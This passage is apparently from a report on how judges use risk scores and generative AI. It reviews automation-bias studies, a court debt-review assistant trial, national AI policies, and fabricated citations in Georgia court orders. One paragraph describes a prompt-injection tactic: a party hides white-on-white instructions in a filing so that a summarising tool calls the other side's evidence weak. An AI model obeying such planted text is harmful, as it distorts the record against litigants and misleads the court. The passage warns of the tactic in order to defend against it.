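The mid-Atlantic study therefore seems the better guide to whether judges can tell a wrong score from a right one. It also fits earlier work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants accused of minor offenses and detain low-risk defendants accused of serious ones.

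Judges can also override an algorithm's advice unequally across defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac of a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Judges often departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment all predicted departures towards leniency, and being young might help a defendant. Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice would suggest, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think bias against an out-group may explain. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that always following the tool would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. That estimate is tentative because it assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

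### Why people accept a wrong answer

Checking a machine's output takes effort, and if the tool is usually right, checking seldom finds an error. A busy reader may start to treat the output as a reason to skip the other evidence. This automation bias does most harm when people accept a wrong answer to a question they would have got right alone. A judge who accepts a wrong score might have made the same mistake unaided, so researchers can detect the bias only if they know what people would have decided without the tool.

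Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. In Virginia, the risk-scoring tool's influence fell over time. In one laboratory experiment they cite, people who saw an algorithm's prediction changed their own in only 7% of cases. Judges seem to err at least as much by wrongly overriding scores as by blindly accepting them.

This may not hold for text written by generative AI. A bail judge sees the defendant and often forms an opinion of him before looking at the risk score, so a wrong score may conflict with her own impression. A fluent draft with plausible citations gives a judge much less reason to suspect an error.

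Accountability can also make machine advice more attractive. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) examined bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges already had access to risk predictions when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to demand money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The method for calculating risk stayed the same, yet decisions not to demand money rose by about 50% in these cases. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, in cases close to the cut-off, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself. The rate of decisions not to demand money rose by about 15 percentage points even among people accused of minor offences with no risk factors, whom any judge would recognise as low-risk.

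Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant reoffends. Her results are consistent with this, though blame is difficult to observe directly. The change does not prove automation bias, since releasing these defendants may well have been right. But it does mean that adding the words "release recommended" to a score can affect what judges decide.

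*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges' behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about a harmless one who stayed in jail, so electoral pressure rewards caution more than accuracy. Requiring judges to explain their decisions might work differently, but the study did not test that.

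Researchers have less direct evidence from courts about the effects of time pressure and the order in which judges see the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in general research on automation bias, workload and thinking styles affect how people respond to decision aids. They also list experiments in which judges showed anchoring, the tendency for an early number to pull later estimates towards it. This suggests that a judge should form a provisional view before looking at a score. However, judges in other experiments showed confirmation bias, so a judge who has already formed a view may dismiss a correct score. The Wisconsin trial varied whether commissioners saw the score but not when, so it cannot show which order works better.

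### An AI assistant for debt cases

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether the design of an AI tool can make errors easier to catch. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the court can give the plaintiff a default judgment, but it should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives as many as 30,000 such requests a year in debt cases, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. The researchers worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build an AI assistant for this review.

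Trained law students read 188 case files to establish the right answers. Three students read each file independently, and the majority answer on each requirement became the label. The court, working without AI, had granted judgment in all 188 cases. According to the labels, it should have refused 4% outright and reduced the award in 10%, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

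The researchers then gave 66 other law students 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student had ten minutes to review each of 12 case files and decide whether it met each of seven requirements. The assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, recommended an answer for each requirement and cited passages in the file. The table shows how often each was right.

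| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and claim filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

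On average, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by about a quarter. It helped most where students would otherwise have had to search many pages for one fact. Students who had it were slightly more accurate as a group than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. This suggests they corrected some of its mistakes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

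Most files met most requirements, so a reviewer could score well on accuracy while missing many defects. In the 18 evaluations where the plaintiff had asked for more than the complaint allowed, students caught 61% of the defects alone and 94% with the assistant. For the 19 defective addresses, they caught 68% alone and 63% with the assistant, a difference of one case. Both samples are very small.

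The assistant's main safeguard against automation bias was its citations. It extracted quotations and tables from the file, automatically checked that each one appeared there, and wrote its recommendation only from those that did. Users could click a citation to see the passage highlighted on the original page. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while verifiable evidence may make them less likely to.

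Students caught most of the assistant's errors, but across the requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had got right. The citations may have kept this number low, though this is untested because no group received recommendations without citations.

Court staff are more experienced than these students, but they have less than half as much time and might click on fewer citations. They would also use the assistant for months, long enough to become complacent or wary. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court that should help to show how these differences affect checking.

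Other experiments with law students have had mixed results. Worledge and colleagues cite one from 2024 in which 206 students read legal complaints with AI help. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. Perhaps highlighting helps because it directs readers to the original text, while readers given a summary must either trust it or read the whole complaint.

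Debt review consists of yes-or-no questions that a reviewer can answer from the file. A judge who reads a chatbot's draft opinion must also notice misread precedents and missing arguments, so the students' success is at best weak evidence of how well judges would do that.

### The arithmetic of a human filter

Even a judge who catches most of a tool's errors may improve the results very little, because she may also change outputs that were correct. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases, and the judge catches 60% of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs. The errors she misses leave 4% of all cases wrong, and her wrong changes add another 4.5%, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 8.5%.

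With *e*, *c* and *f* standing, as before, for the tool's error rate, the share of its errors that the judge corrects and the share of its correct outputs that she spoils,

remaining error = e × (1 − c) + f × (1 − e)

The next table keeps the same judge, with *c* at 60% and *f* at 5%, and changes only the quality of the tool.

| Tool's error rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Error after review |
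|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 4.75% | 6.75% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 12.0% |
| 30% | 12.0% | 3.5% | 15.5% |

This judge's review cuts the worst tool's errors nearly in half but nearly triples the best tool's errors. Her review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when the tool is wrong in about 7.7% of cases.

In practice, *c* and *f* would probably not stay fixed. Someone who trusts an accurate tool may change fewer of its correct outputs but also catch fewer of its errors. Automation bias lowers *c*, and overconfidence raises *f*. If a judge's overrides are unrelated to whether the tool is right, *c* equals *f*, and review raises the error rate whenever the tool is right more than half the time. For example, if the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, a judge who overrides 20% of its outputs at random would raise the error rate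 from 10% to 26%.

In the debt experiment, students who used the assistant were wrong on 8% of the address questions, compared with 11% for the assistant alone. On whether the request was consistent with the complaint, the students were wrong more often than the assistant, 9% compared with 7%. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but the second is what one would expect if reviewers introduce more errors than they correct.

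The formula weights all errors equally, though they are rarely equally bad. A court that considers needless detention much worse than a missed hearing could reasonably accept a higher total error rate if it meant fewer people in jail. The formula also assumes that changing a wrong output makes it right. That is true for yes-or-no questions, but a judge who deletes an invented case from a draft may replace it with a real one that does not support the point.

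### When review helps

Whether review reduces errors depends first on the judge. The mid-Atlantic results suggest that letting every judge override the tool freely would sacrifice some of its accuracy, but banning overrides would stop the best judges from improving on it. Courts would struggle to identify these judges in advance because experience does not predict who they are. Courts could instead evaluate judges' past overrides, but only for decisions whose outcomes are later observed.

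How well judges catch errors also depends on the task. Review works best when checking an answer is much quicker than producing it, as with looking up a citation or finding a payment date on a highlighted page. It works less well for predictions of whether a defendant will come back to court, because rereading the file does not reveal the answer.

Finally, judges need relevant information that the tool lacks. In the mid-Atlantic city, the less skilled judges knew which defendants had an out-of-state address, which the algorithm did not use. They were more likely to detain those defendants, although an out-of-state address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

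## Deciding what a court may give to an AI tool

A court's first chance to prevent an AI error is when it decides which tasks a tool may do. The bail and debt-case studies suggest that whether a court allows a tool should depend on the task. Court policies mostly allow a tool to correct a judge's grammar and forbid it to decide a case, but they differ on the tasks between those two.

### Questions to ask about a task

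Suppose a judge in a custody dispute has a 400-page transcript and wants a chatbot to prepare a chronology. She should first decide what she is asking for. "Help with the transcript" could mean listing dated events, summarising each witness's evidence or finding contradictions, and each task needs more judgment than the one before.

She then needs to know whether she can check the result. If each entry gives a page number, she can confirm it in seconds, but she will not notice a missing event unless she reads the transcript. Sir Colin Birss, now the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes his defence that it did "a task which I was about to do and which I knew the answer". That standard rules out much legal research, because judges usually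 research what they do not already know.

Whether an AI tool's output affects the outcome depends on the case as well as the task. A chronology is usually background, but if the dispute depends on whether the father stopped visiting before or after the mother moved away, one wrong date could decide it.

The transcript also contains a child's name and medical history. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges in England and Wales must treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. A private tool mostly solves this problem, but it may keep its own record of what judges type. According to Lebovits's *AI and the Courts* (2026), the Microsoft chatbot that New York's courts prefer logs judges' prompts, and administrators can retrieve them for audits or disciplinary cases. Lebovits, a New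 York judge, advises colleagues to treat their prompts as institutional records. A judge who tries out a tentative view of a pending case on the chatbot therefore leaves a copy with the court's administration, which seems an underrated threat to her independence.

Nearly all the policies hold the judge responsible for the result. Quebec's chief judges wrote in their guidelines that "no error can be attributed to the tool used," as quoted in Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. That is fair only if the judge could have checked the output, so a court should not give an AI tool a task that fails the earlier questions.

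### Three groups of tasks

Clerical work includes scheduling, standard notices, proofreading, routine emails and removing names from judgments, which English judges already use AI to do. In New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026), Birss explains that the judge writes the judgment as usual, the tool suggests what to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. Clerical work doesn't affect who wins, but mistakes in it can still do harm. A family judgment that leaves in one identifying detail may expose a child, and the court can't easily undo that.

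The second group is research and summary. ABA Journal reports that Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in San Diego, uses AI to make timelines and summarise transcripts before settlement conferences. Scott Schlegel, an appellate judge in Louisiana, searches long case records with a tool that gives a record citation for each result. He tells judges to treat AI like a first-year law clerk and double-check everything.

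Summaries are harder to supervise than they look. The English guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task but requires judges to read the underlying documents, so a summary can help a judge navigate a file but cannot replace reading it. A party can also sabotage a summary by hiding instructions in a document, for example in white text on a white page, that the software will read but a person will not see. A hidden line might tell the tool to describe the other side's evidence as weak. Both the English guidance and the Quebec guidelines warn about this.

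The last group of tasks includes deciding which witness to believe, resolving disputed facts, exercising discretion, and ruling on guilt, bail or sentence. Nearly every policy keeps AI out of these tasks. The Indian Express's *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy* describes one of the strictest policies, from April 2026, which bars AI from any bail or sentencing consideration and treats a violation as professional misconduct.

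Most of these policies cover generative AI, while other law governs risk scores. A judge may therefore have to avoid using a chatbot for a bail decision but still receive a statistical score on the same defendant. One argument for treating the two differently is that researchers can test a score on thousands of past cases and the defence usually sees it. But the evidence on how judges use these scores is not encouraging enough for courts to assume the different treatment is justified.

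Some tasks are hard to classify. In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, sorted uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited. According to Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026), the limited uses include spotting inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying the usual range of sentences or damages, and translating preliminary reasons. A judge may use AI for these only if she verifies the result independently. All three come close to deciding the case, but a judge can check the results against the record or earlier cases.

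### What the rules permit and forbid

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts gave federal judges interim guidance in July 2025. The guidance permits them to use and experiment with AI, cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, and encourages each court to write its own policy. Courts seem slow to do so, since about a quarter of the judges surveyed that December had no official policy for their chambers.

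New York controls the choice of tool more tightly. Under its Interim Policy, which took effect in October 2025, judges and staff may use only generative tools that the courts' technology division has approved, according to the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). The first approved list included ChatGPT, although the policy described general-purpose programs as unsuitable for legal research and writing. Lebovits reports that by May 2026 the division had removed ChatGPT from the list and blocked it on court devices.

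Approval means only that a product is technologically safe to use. Lebovits complains that judges in 47 states have Westlaw's AI research product while New York's do not. New York judges have a chatbot that protects confidential data but does not draw on a legal database, and the policy requires them to confirm its output through independent research without AI.

California has a binding rule and a non-binding standard, both from 2025. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* summarises them. Rule 10.430 requires any court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy for its staff, and for judges when they are not deciding cases. Standard 10.80 makes similar recommendations for judges who are deciding cases. The binding rule therefore does not cover judges' decisions in cases, where an error would matter most,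 perhaps because the state's Judicial Council did not want to tell judges how to decide them.

In England and Wales, judges have the October 2025 guidance and a newer institutional policy, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). Legal Cheek reports that under the statement only a central steering group will oversee the development, testing and deployment of tools, and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. The October 2025 guidance advises against using AI for legal research, but Scottish Legal News' *England* describes a government plan to trial AI assistants whose tasks include legal research for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The plan does not directly contradict the guidance, because much of the guidance is about public chatbots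 and the trial might use something better. Judges who take part will still need to know which advice applies.

Quebec's four chief judges signed common guidelines on 31 August 2026, months after a newspaper reported that a ruling in the province had cited nonexistent cases. *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »* (Vernier, 2026) sets out their test. A judge must not use a tool that would determine the outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or formulate reasons. She may have AI correct, rephrase or translate text she has already written, but may not give it a draft judgment. Nor may she ask it for outside information that could influence the decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate that information.

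In Italy, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and making orders. The Ministry of Justice authorises the use of AI in the ordinary courts until the EU's AI Act is fully in effect.

| Rules | Allow | Forbid or advise against | Require or recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, July 2025 | General use and experiments | Delegating core functions such as deciding cases | Independent checks of all output; extra care with novel legal questions |
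| New York, October 2025 | Approved tools, including for drafting | Replacing the judge's judgment; confidential data in public tools | Training; review for accuracy and bias |
| California, 2025 | Uses that each court's policy permits | Confidential data in public tools | A written policy in any court that allows generative AI |
| England and Wales, October 2025 and October 2026 | Summaries, administrative tasks | Legal research and analysis (advice); letting AI determine an outcome | Reading the underlying documents; approval of every output by the judge |
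| Quebec, August 2026 | Rewording a judge's own text; descriptive summaries; searches within a given source | Legal reasoning, assessing evidence, drafting reasons | Checking output against notes, recordings or documents; abstaining when in doubt |
| Canadian Judicial Council, October 2026 | Editing; chronologies of undisputed facts | Resolving questions of law or fact; assessing credibility | Independent verification of high-risk uses |
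| Italy, September 2025 | Uses that the ministry authorises | Any decision on law, facts, evidence or orders by anyone but the judge | Ministry authorisation |

Jurisdictions disagree most sharply about drafting. Quebec forbids AI to write any part of the reasons. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, South Carolina forbids judges and staff to use AI to draft orders and opinions "without direct human oversight and approval", which in effect allows supervised drafting. According to Lebovits, New York's position is that "a judge may delegate drafting, but never judgment." Italy's statute reserves decisions to the judge but does not specify who writes the reasons.

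### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI tools more than the judges who use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to particular facts. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A court that uses the system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

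Article 6(3) exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must do only limited work, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already finished, or preparing for the real assessment. Examples in the Act's preamble include polishing the language of a finished document, indexing and searching files, and translating initial documents. The preamble also places purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, outside the high-risk class. A system that profiles individuals can never use the exemption, so a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending would remain high-risk.

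The exemption fits proofreading well, but it fits translation and search less well because a mistranslated letter or a missed precedent can change the outcome of a case. The developer first assesses whether its own product is exempt, and it has an interest in finding that it is.

General-purpose chatbots are also hard to classify, because whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its developer intends, and a chatbot sold for general use is not built for courts. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's duties. This provision might well cover a court that officially adopted a chatbot for legal research, but it is much less clear that it would cover a judge who typed in a single question.

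Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. This is unusually specific for a statute, but awareness may not be enough. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors the overseers should catch, and a court could comply without learning whether its judges' overrides help.

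None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, European judges rely on national law and their courts' own guidance.

### Asking a chatbot what words mean

American judges often interpret contracts and statutes by their ordinary meaning, which they look up in dictionaries. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), dictionaries did not help Judge Kevin Newsom decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", so he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the court considered the sentence of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier for about a minute. The sentencing rules were harsher if he had "physically restrained" his victim, and Newsom asked three models ten times each what that phrase means. The models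 consistently described some tangible force, such as holding or tying a person. Precedent required the opposite result, and Newsom used the answers to argue that the court should reconsider that precedent.

He published both experiments as concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the result. He mainly argued that language models may be good evidence of how people use words, because they learn from enormous amounts of everyday writing and take account of context. He also thought they were accessible and fairly transparent compared with other ways of studying usage. He acknowledged that they hallucinate, miss speech that never reaches the internet, and could be open to manipulation.

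In March 2025, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, the successor to Bard, Newsom's trampoline question ten times each for *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. GPT-4 answered yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini leaned towards no all ten times, usually with the phrase "generally not considered 'landscaping'". Bard had been more neutral when Newsom asked, and Google had replaced it three months before he published. A judge could therefore have cited whichever model supported the ruling they wanted on coverage.

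The wording of a question may also affect the answer. Newsom did not test different versions of his questions. Nielsen and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Choi on the instability of legal analysis by language models. They attribute much of the problem to the chat window, which shows one answer and does not show how much the next might differ. They recommend ChainForge, an open-source program that sends many versions of a question to several models at once and saves every answer with its prompt.

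Such a program would make the experiment easier to repeat and criticise, but it would not establish that the answer is right. Ten answers from one model are less independent than ten people's answers because they all come from the same training, and different models may agree because they learned from much the same text. Someone also has to read the answers and decide what they have in common, as Newsom did with his 30, which brings back the discretion he hoped to reduce.

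Dictionaries also disagree, and judges have long picked the one that suits them. Saved prompts can at least be inspected. But a 2024 dictionary will have the same entry in 2030, while a litigant may be unable to consult the model a judge used last spring. Both models in the 2025 test are now old, and newer ones might agree about trampolines, but the losing party would still have no way of knowing whether the next version will.

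Nielsen and colleagues also hypothesize that judges will turn to chatbots mainly in hard cases, where the tools may be least reliable. *Snell* fits this hypothesis, since Newsom had struggled with the question for hours before asking a chatbot. On the whole, a chatbot's answer seems acceptable as a prompt for further thought or as material for the parties to argue over, but too unstable to count as evidence of meaning.

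### When drafting becomes deciding

Most of the policies assume that judges can separate writing from deciding. Quebec's guidelines contain the most careful attempt to separate the two. As Vernier explains, they distinguish descriptive selection (reporting who said what and in what order) from normative selection (choosing what is relevant or credible), and they allow AI to help only with the first.

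The distinction is difficult to maintain in practice. A two-page summary of 200 pages of testimony leaves out nearly everything, and choosing what to leave out requires a judgment about what matters. Even rephrasing can change a finding. If a judge writes that a witness "was probably mistaken" and the tool changes this to "was not credible", a finding of honest error becomes something close to a finding that the witness lied.

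In *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire* (Vernier, 2026), the Toronto lawyer Dmitry Shniger agrees with the substance of the guidelines but objects that restricting AI to neutral summaries wastes its ability to find inconsistencies. He has a point, because if a tool reports that a witness gave two different dates, the judge can look up both passages in a minute, while checking a summary for omissions takes longer. The Canadian Judicial Council allows searches for inconsistencies with verification, which seems better. But a judge might search only one side's testimony, and then think those witnesses less reliable because nobody looked for contradictions in the other side's.

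Drafting is the hardest case. Nielsen and colleagues discuss a 2024 study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of judges in Shenzhen, China, who decided the outcome first and then prompted a language model for reasons. Formally, these judges delegated nothing. But the model always produced arguments for the result they had chosen, and Liu and Li warn that judges easily overlook errors that support their own decision. A judge who writes the reasons and cannot find a sound one for a step may have to reconsider it, but that check is lost when a model can write a plausible reason for either side.

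Courts need not ban AI drafting, since they accept drafts from law clerks. But a clerk can tell the judge when an argument does not work. Courts that allow AI drafts could add a similar check. Before the tool writes anything, the judge would note her answer on each disputed issue, with the evidence and authority for it, since a judge who cannot do this has not yet decided the case.

Using AI on a finished text carries less risk of this kind. Birss uploads each completed judgment to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check it for clarity and consistency, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). Such a check might occasionally reveal a flaw that changes the outcome, which should be welcome provided that the judge works through the problem herself. Quebec's judges, by contrast, must not give an AI tool their draft judgments, partly because their courts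 have no approved, secure tool.

Quebec has set two different limits on judges' use of AI within a year. Millán (2025), in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, reported that the court would let some 20 judges use AI for research, translation and help with draft judgments, while keeping it out of decisions. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* excluded any automation of legal reasoning. Twenty-two volunteers, about 11% of the court's judges, took part between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the court's *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). Five months later, the court's chief justice signed the guidelines that bar AI from drafting reasons.

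The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) explains that the court started the pilot because some judges were already using AI tools on their own, without supervision. A ban may not stop them. Nobody outside chambers can easily tell whether a judge wrote her own reasons unless a mistake reveals that she didn't, so these rules depend mostly on judges' willingness to follow them.

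## Checking a draft ruling before it is signed

Quebec forbids judges to draft reasons with AI and New York allows it, but a judge in either place may receive a draft without knowing whether a clerk, a lawyer or a chatbot wrote it. It is therefore safest to check every draft as if software had written part of it. Careful chambers looked up authorities and checked quotations against their sources long before ChatGPT, but they can no longer treat good prose as a sign that the drafter did the research.

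### Proposed orders

A party's errors reach a ruling most easily through a proposed order, because any false case in it becomes part of the ruling when the judge signs. A false case in a brief gets in only if the judge or her clerk repeats it. The judge has often decided who should win by the time the draft arrives, so she has little reason to read it sceptically. Georgia's appellate courts dealt with three such orders between June 2025 and June 2026.

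A DeKalb County judge signed the order in the divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam* in May 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025). The order cited two fictitious cases that also appeared in the husband's written response to the petition. That response cited seven cases in all, and Watkins could find none of them, so the trial judge could have discovered the problem by looking up any one of the seven.

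The wife pointed out the two fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not address them and argued instead that the appeals court could not review the trial judge's findings because the wife had supplied no transcript of the hearing. That argument often works because Georgia's appellate judges presume that a trial court followed the law unless the record shows otherwise. Watkins held that two nonexistent cases in the order were enough to rebut the presumption, and that his court could not meaningfully review an order that cited them. He was "troubled" by the fake cases but did not blame the trial judge.

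*Payne v. State* involved much more serious consequences. Hannah Payne, sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked the trial court for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI to draft both the brief opposing the request and a proposed order denying it, and did not verify the citations. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026) reports that the judge adopted much of her draft order, including fabricated citations. The court issued the order in September 2025. Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor* recounts that the justices of the state's highest court raised the false citations at oral argument the following March. Leslie replied that someone had revised her order and that she did not believe the citations had been in her version. Nine days later she admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI.

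The Supreme Court of Georgia's opinion in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026) also suggests how hard it is to find every error. The justices first listed nine citations in the order that were fictitious or did not support the point. Leslie then reviewed her own trial briefs and reported twelve more, one of which, *Bryant v. State*, seems not to exist and was also in the signed order. The justices later found *Hamm v. State*, a real case that did not support the point and was on neither list. The order therefore contained at least eleven bad citations, and finding them took more than one deliberate search.

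The justices cancelled the order and told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. The only reason they gave was "the unfortunate circumstances that have led us to this point". They probably did this because Leslie had submitted bad citations in the trial briefs, the proposed order and the appeal brief, so another draft from her office would have deserved little trust. Payne's lawyers also had an interest in what the order said. If the court writes its own order, someone without a stake in the case has to find each authority.

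The ban on drafts from counsel applies only to Payne's case. For other cases, the Supreme Court of Georgia "strongly" encouraged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, keeping in mind that a lawyer may have used AI. It did not criticise the judge who signed the order in Payne's case, and its decision does not stop that judge from using AI to write the replacement.

The third case, *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, began with race discrimination suits by Black former principals, according to *Appeals Panel Flags AI Concerns As It Reverses Lower Court* (Elletson, 2026). Berman quotes the appeals court's list of errors in the trial court's order, which the plaintiffs' attorney had drafted. The order cited the federal law on motions to dismiss, confused constitutional claims with employment discrimination, ignored binding Georgia precedent, misquoted cases and relied on at least one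 hallucinated case. The appeals judges called it "troubling" that counsel had submitted the order and "regrettable" that the trial court had failed to identify any of the errors. This criticism is mild, but it is the most direct criticism of a trial judge in the three cases. A search for nonexistent cases would have found only one of the five kinds of mistake, and a careless lawyer could have made the other four without AI.

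Some trial judges now ask lawyers to vouch for their drafts. In Fulton County, which includes most of Atlanta, Ellerbe (2026) began requiring a certificate at the end of every filing in June, and does not accept mistake or lack of technical expertise or time as an excuse. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations*, issued in July by a colleague on the same court (Emadi, 2026), expressly covers proposed orders.

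A certificate may prompt a lawyer to check a filing and makes it easier to punish one who didn't, but the judge doesn't know whether the lawyer checked. Leslie already had a duty under the court's rules to check her filings. The district attorney told WSB-TV that her office also had a clear policy against using AI, although in her letter to the justices she promised to expand the office's policies to address AI specifically.

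Asking the winning lawyer to draft only the terms of the order, such as who must pay what and by when, seems more effective. The judge can then write the legal reasons herself. If she also wants reasons from the lawyer, she should not count on the opponent to check them, because in *Torres Campos v. Munoz* the opponent copied the fake cases into the order.

### The order of the checks

Starting with the quickest check makes sense because a draft that fails it may need rewriting before anyone spends hours on the other checks.

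| Step | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm that every authority exists | Invented cases, statutes and rules | Real authorities that the draft misuses |
| 2. Compare every quotation with its source | Invented or altered wording | Accurate quotations taken out of context |
| 3. Read each case for the point it supports, and confirm that it is still good law | Irrelevant, misdescribed and overruled cases | Precedents that the draft leaves out |
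| 4. Find every party, date and exhibit in the record | Invented facts and testimony | Facts that the draft leaves out; errors in the record itself |
| 5. Compare the reasons with the arguments in the briefs | Arguments and precedents that the draft ignores | Points that neither side raised |
| 6. Have a second person repeat the checks | The first reader's slips | Errors that both readers are prone to |
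| 7. Confirm that the approved version is the one filed | An early or altered draft | Errors in the approved version |

### Cases and quotations

Michael Wilner, a retired federal magistrate judge, almost put invented law into a ruling in April 2025. He was serving as a special master, a person whom a court appoints to handle part of a case, and had to decide whether the insurer State Farm could withhold internal documents from a customer who was suing it. Wilner found the authorities in the customer's ten-page brief persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up several of them on the legal database Westlaw. One case was real but did not contain the long quotation that the brief attributed to it. Another, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not exist. In his order for the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), he wrote that the episode had almost led to "including those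 bogus materials in a judicial order".

Wilner asked the lawyers about the two problems. They sent a corrected brief the same day. It left out those two errors but contained about half a dozen others that AI had produced. He learned this only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. One of them had used AI to make an outline, and colleagues at a second firm had put the material into the brief without checking it or asking where it came from. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way.

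A judge who finds one false citation should treat the whole document as suspect. If she only asks the lawyer to fix that citation, the lawyer may leave other errors in place.

To confirm that a case exists, a reader should search for both its name and its citation. In *Shahid*, the husband's response cited a nonexistent 2008 case called *Reynolds v. Reynolds*, while the wife relied on a real 2015 case of the same name. Someone who searched only for the name would have found the real case and might have stopped there. When Watkins could not find another case by name or citation, he also searched for its supposed holding. The database should also cover the court that supposedly decided the case. Wilner's search by name covered California and the region's federal courts, which was enough for a supposed California decision but would have missed a real one from Texas. If a search finds nothing,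 the reader should try a second database and then ask whoever wrote the draft.

Software does this step well, and can compare quotations with their sources almost as easily if it has the text of the opinion. The comparison also turns up smaller errors. The lawyers before Wilner replaced the fake quotation with a genuine sentence from the same case but gave the wrong page. Wilner considered wrong page numbers a mild error, though they slow down anyone checking the source. The comparison doesn't show how the court used the words. A judge often sets out an argument before rejecting it, and a draft can quote that passage accurately but present it as the court's own view.

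Someone therefore has to read the case. The lawyers replaced *Booth* with an Arizona Supreme Court decision to support a sentence about what "California courts" think. The decision is real, so an automatic existence check would pass it. Wilner noticed that it came from Arizona and might have relied only partly on California law.

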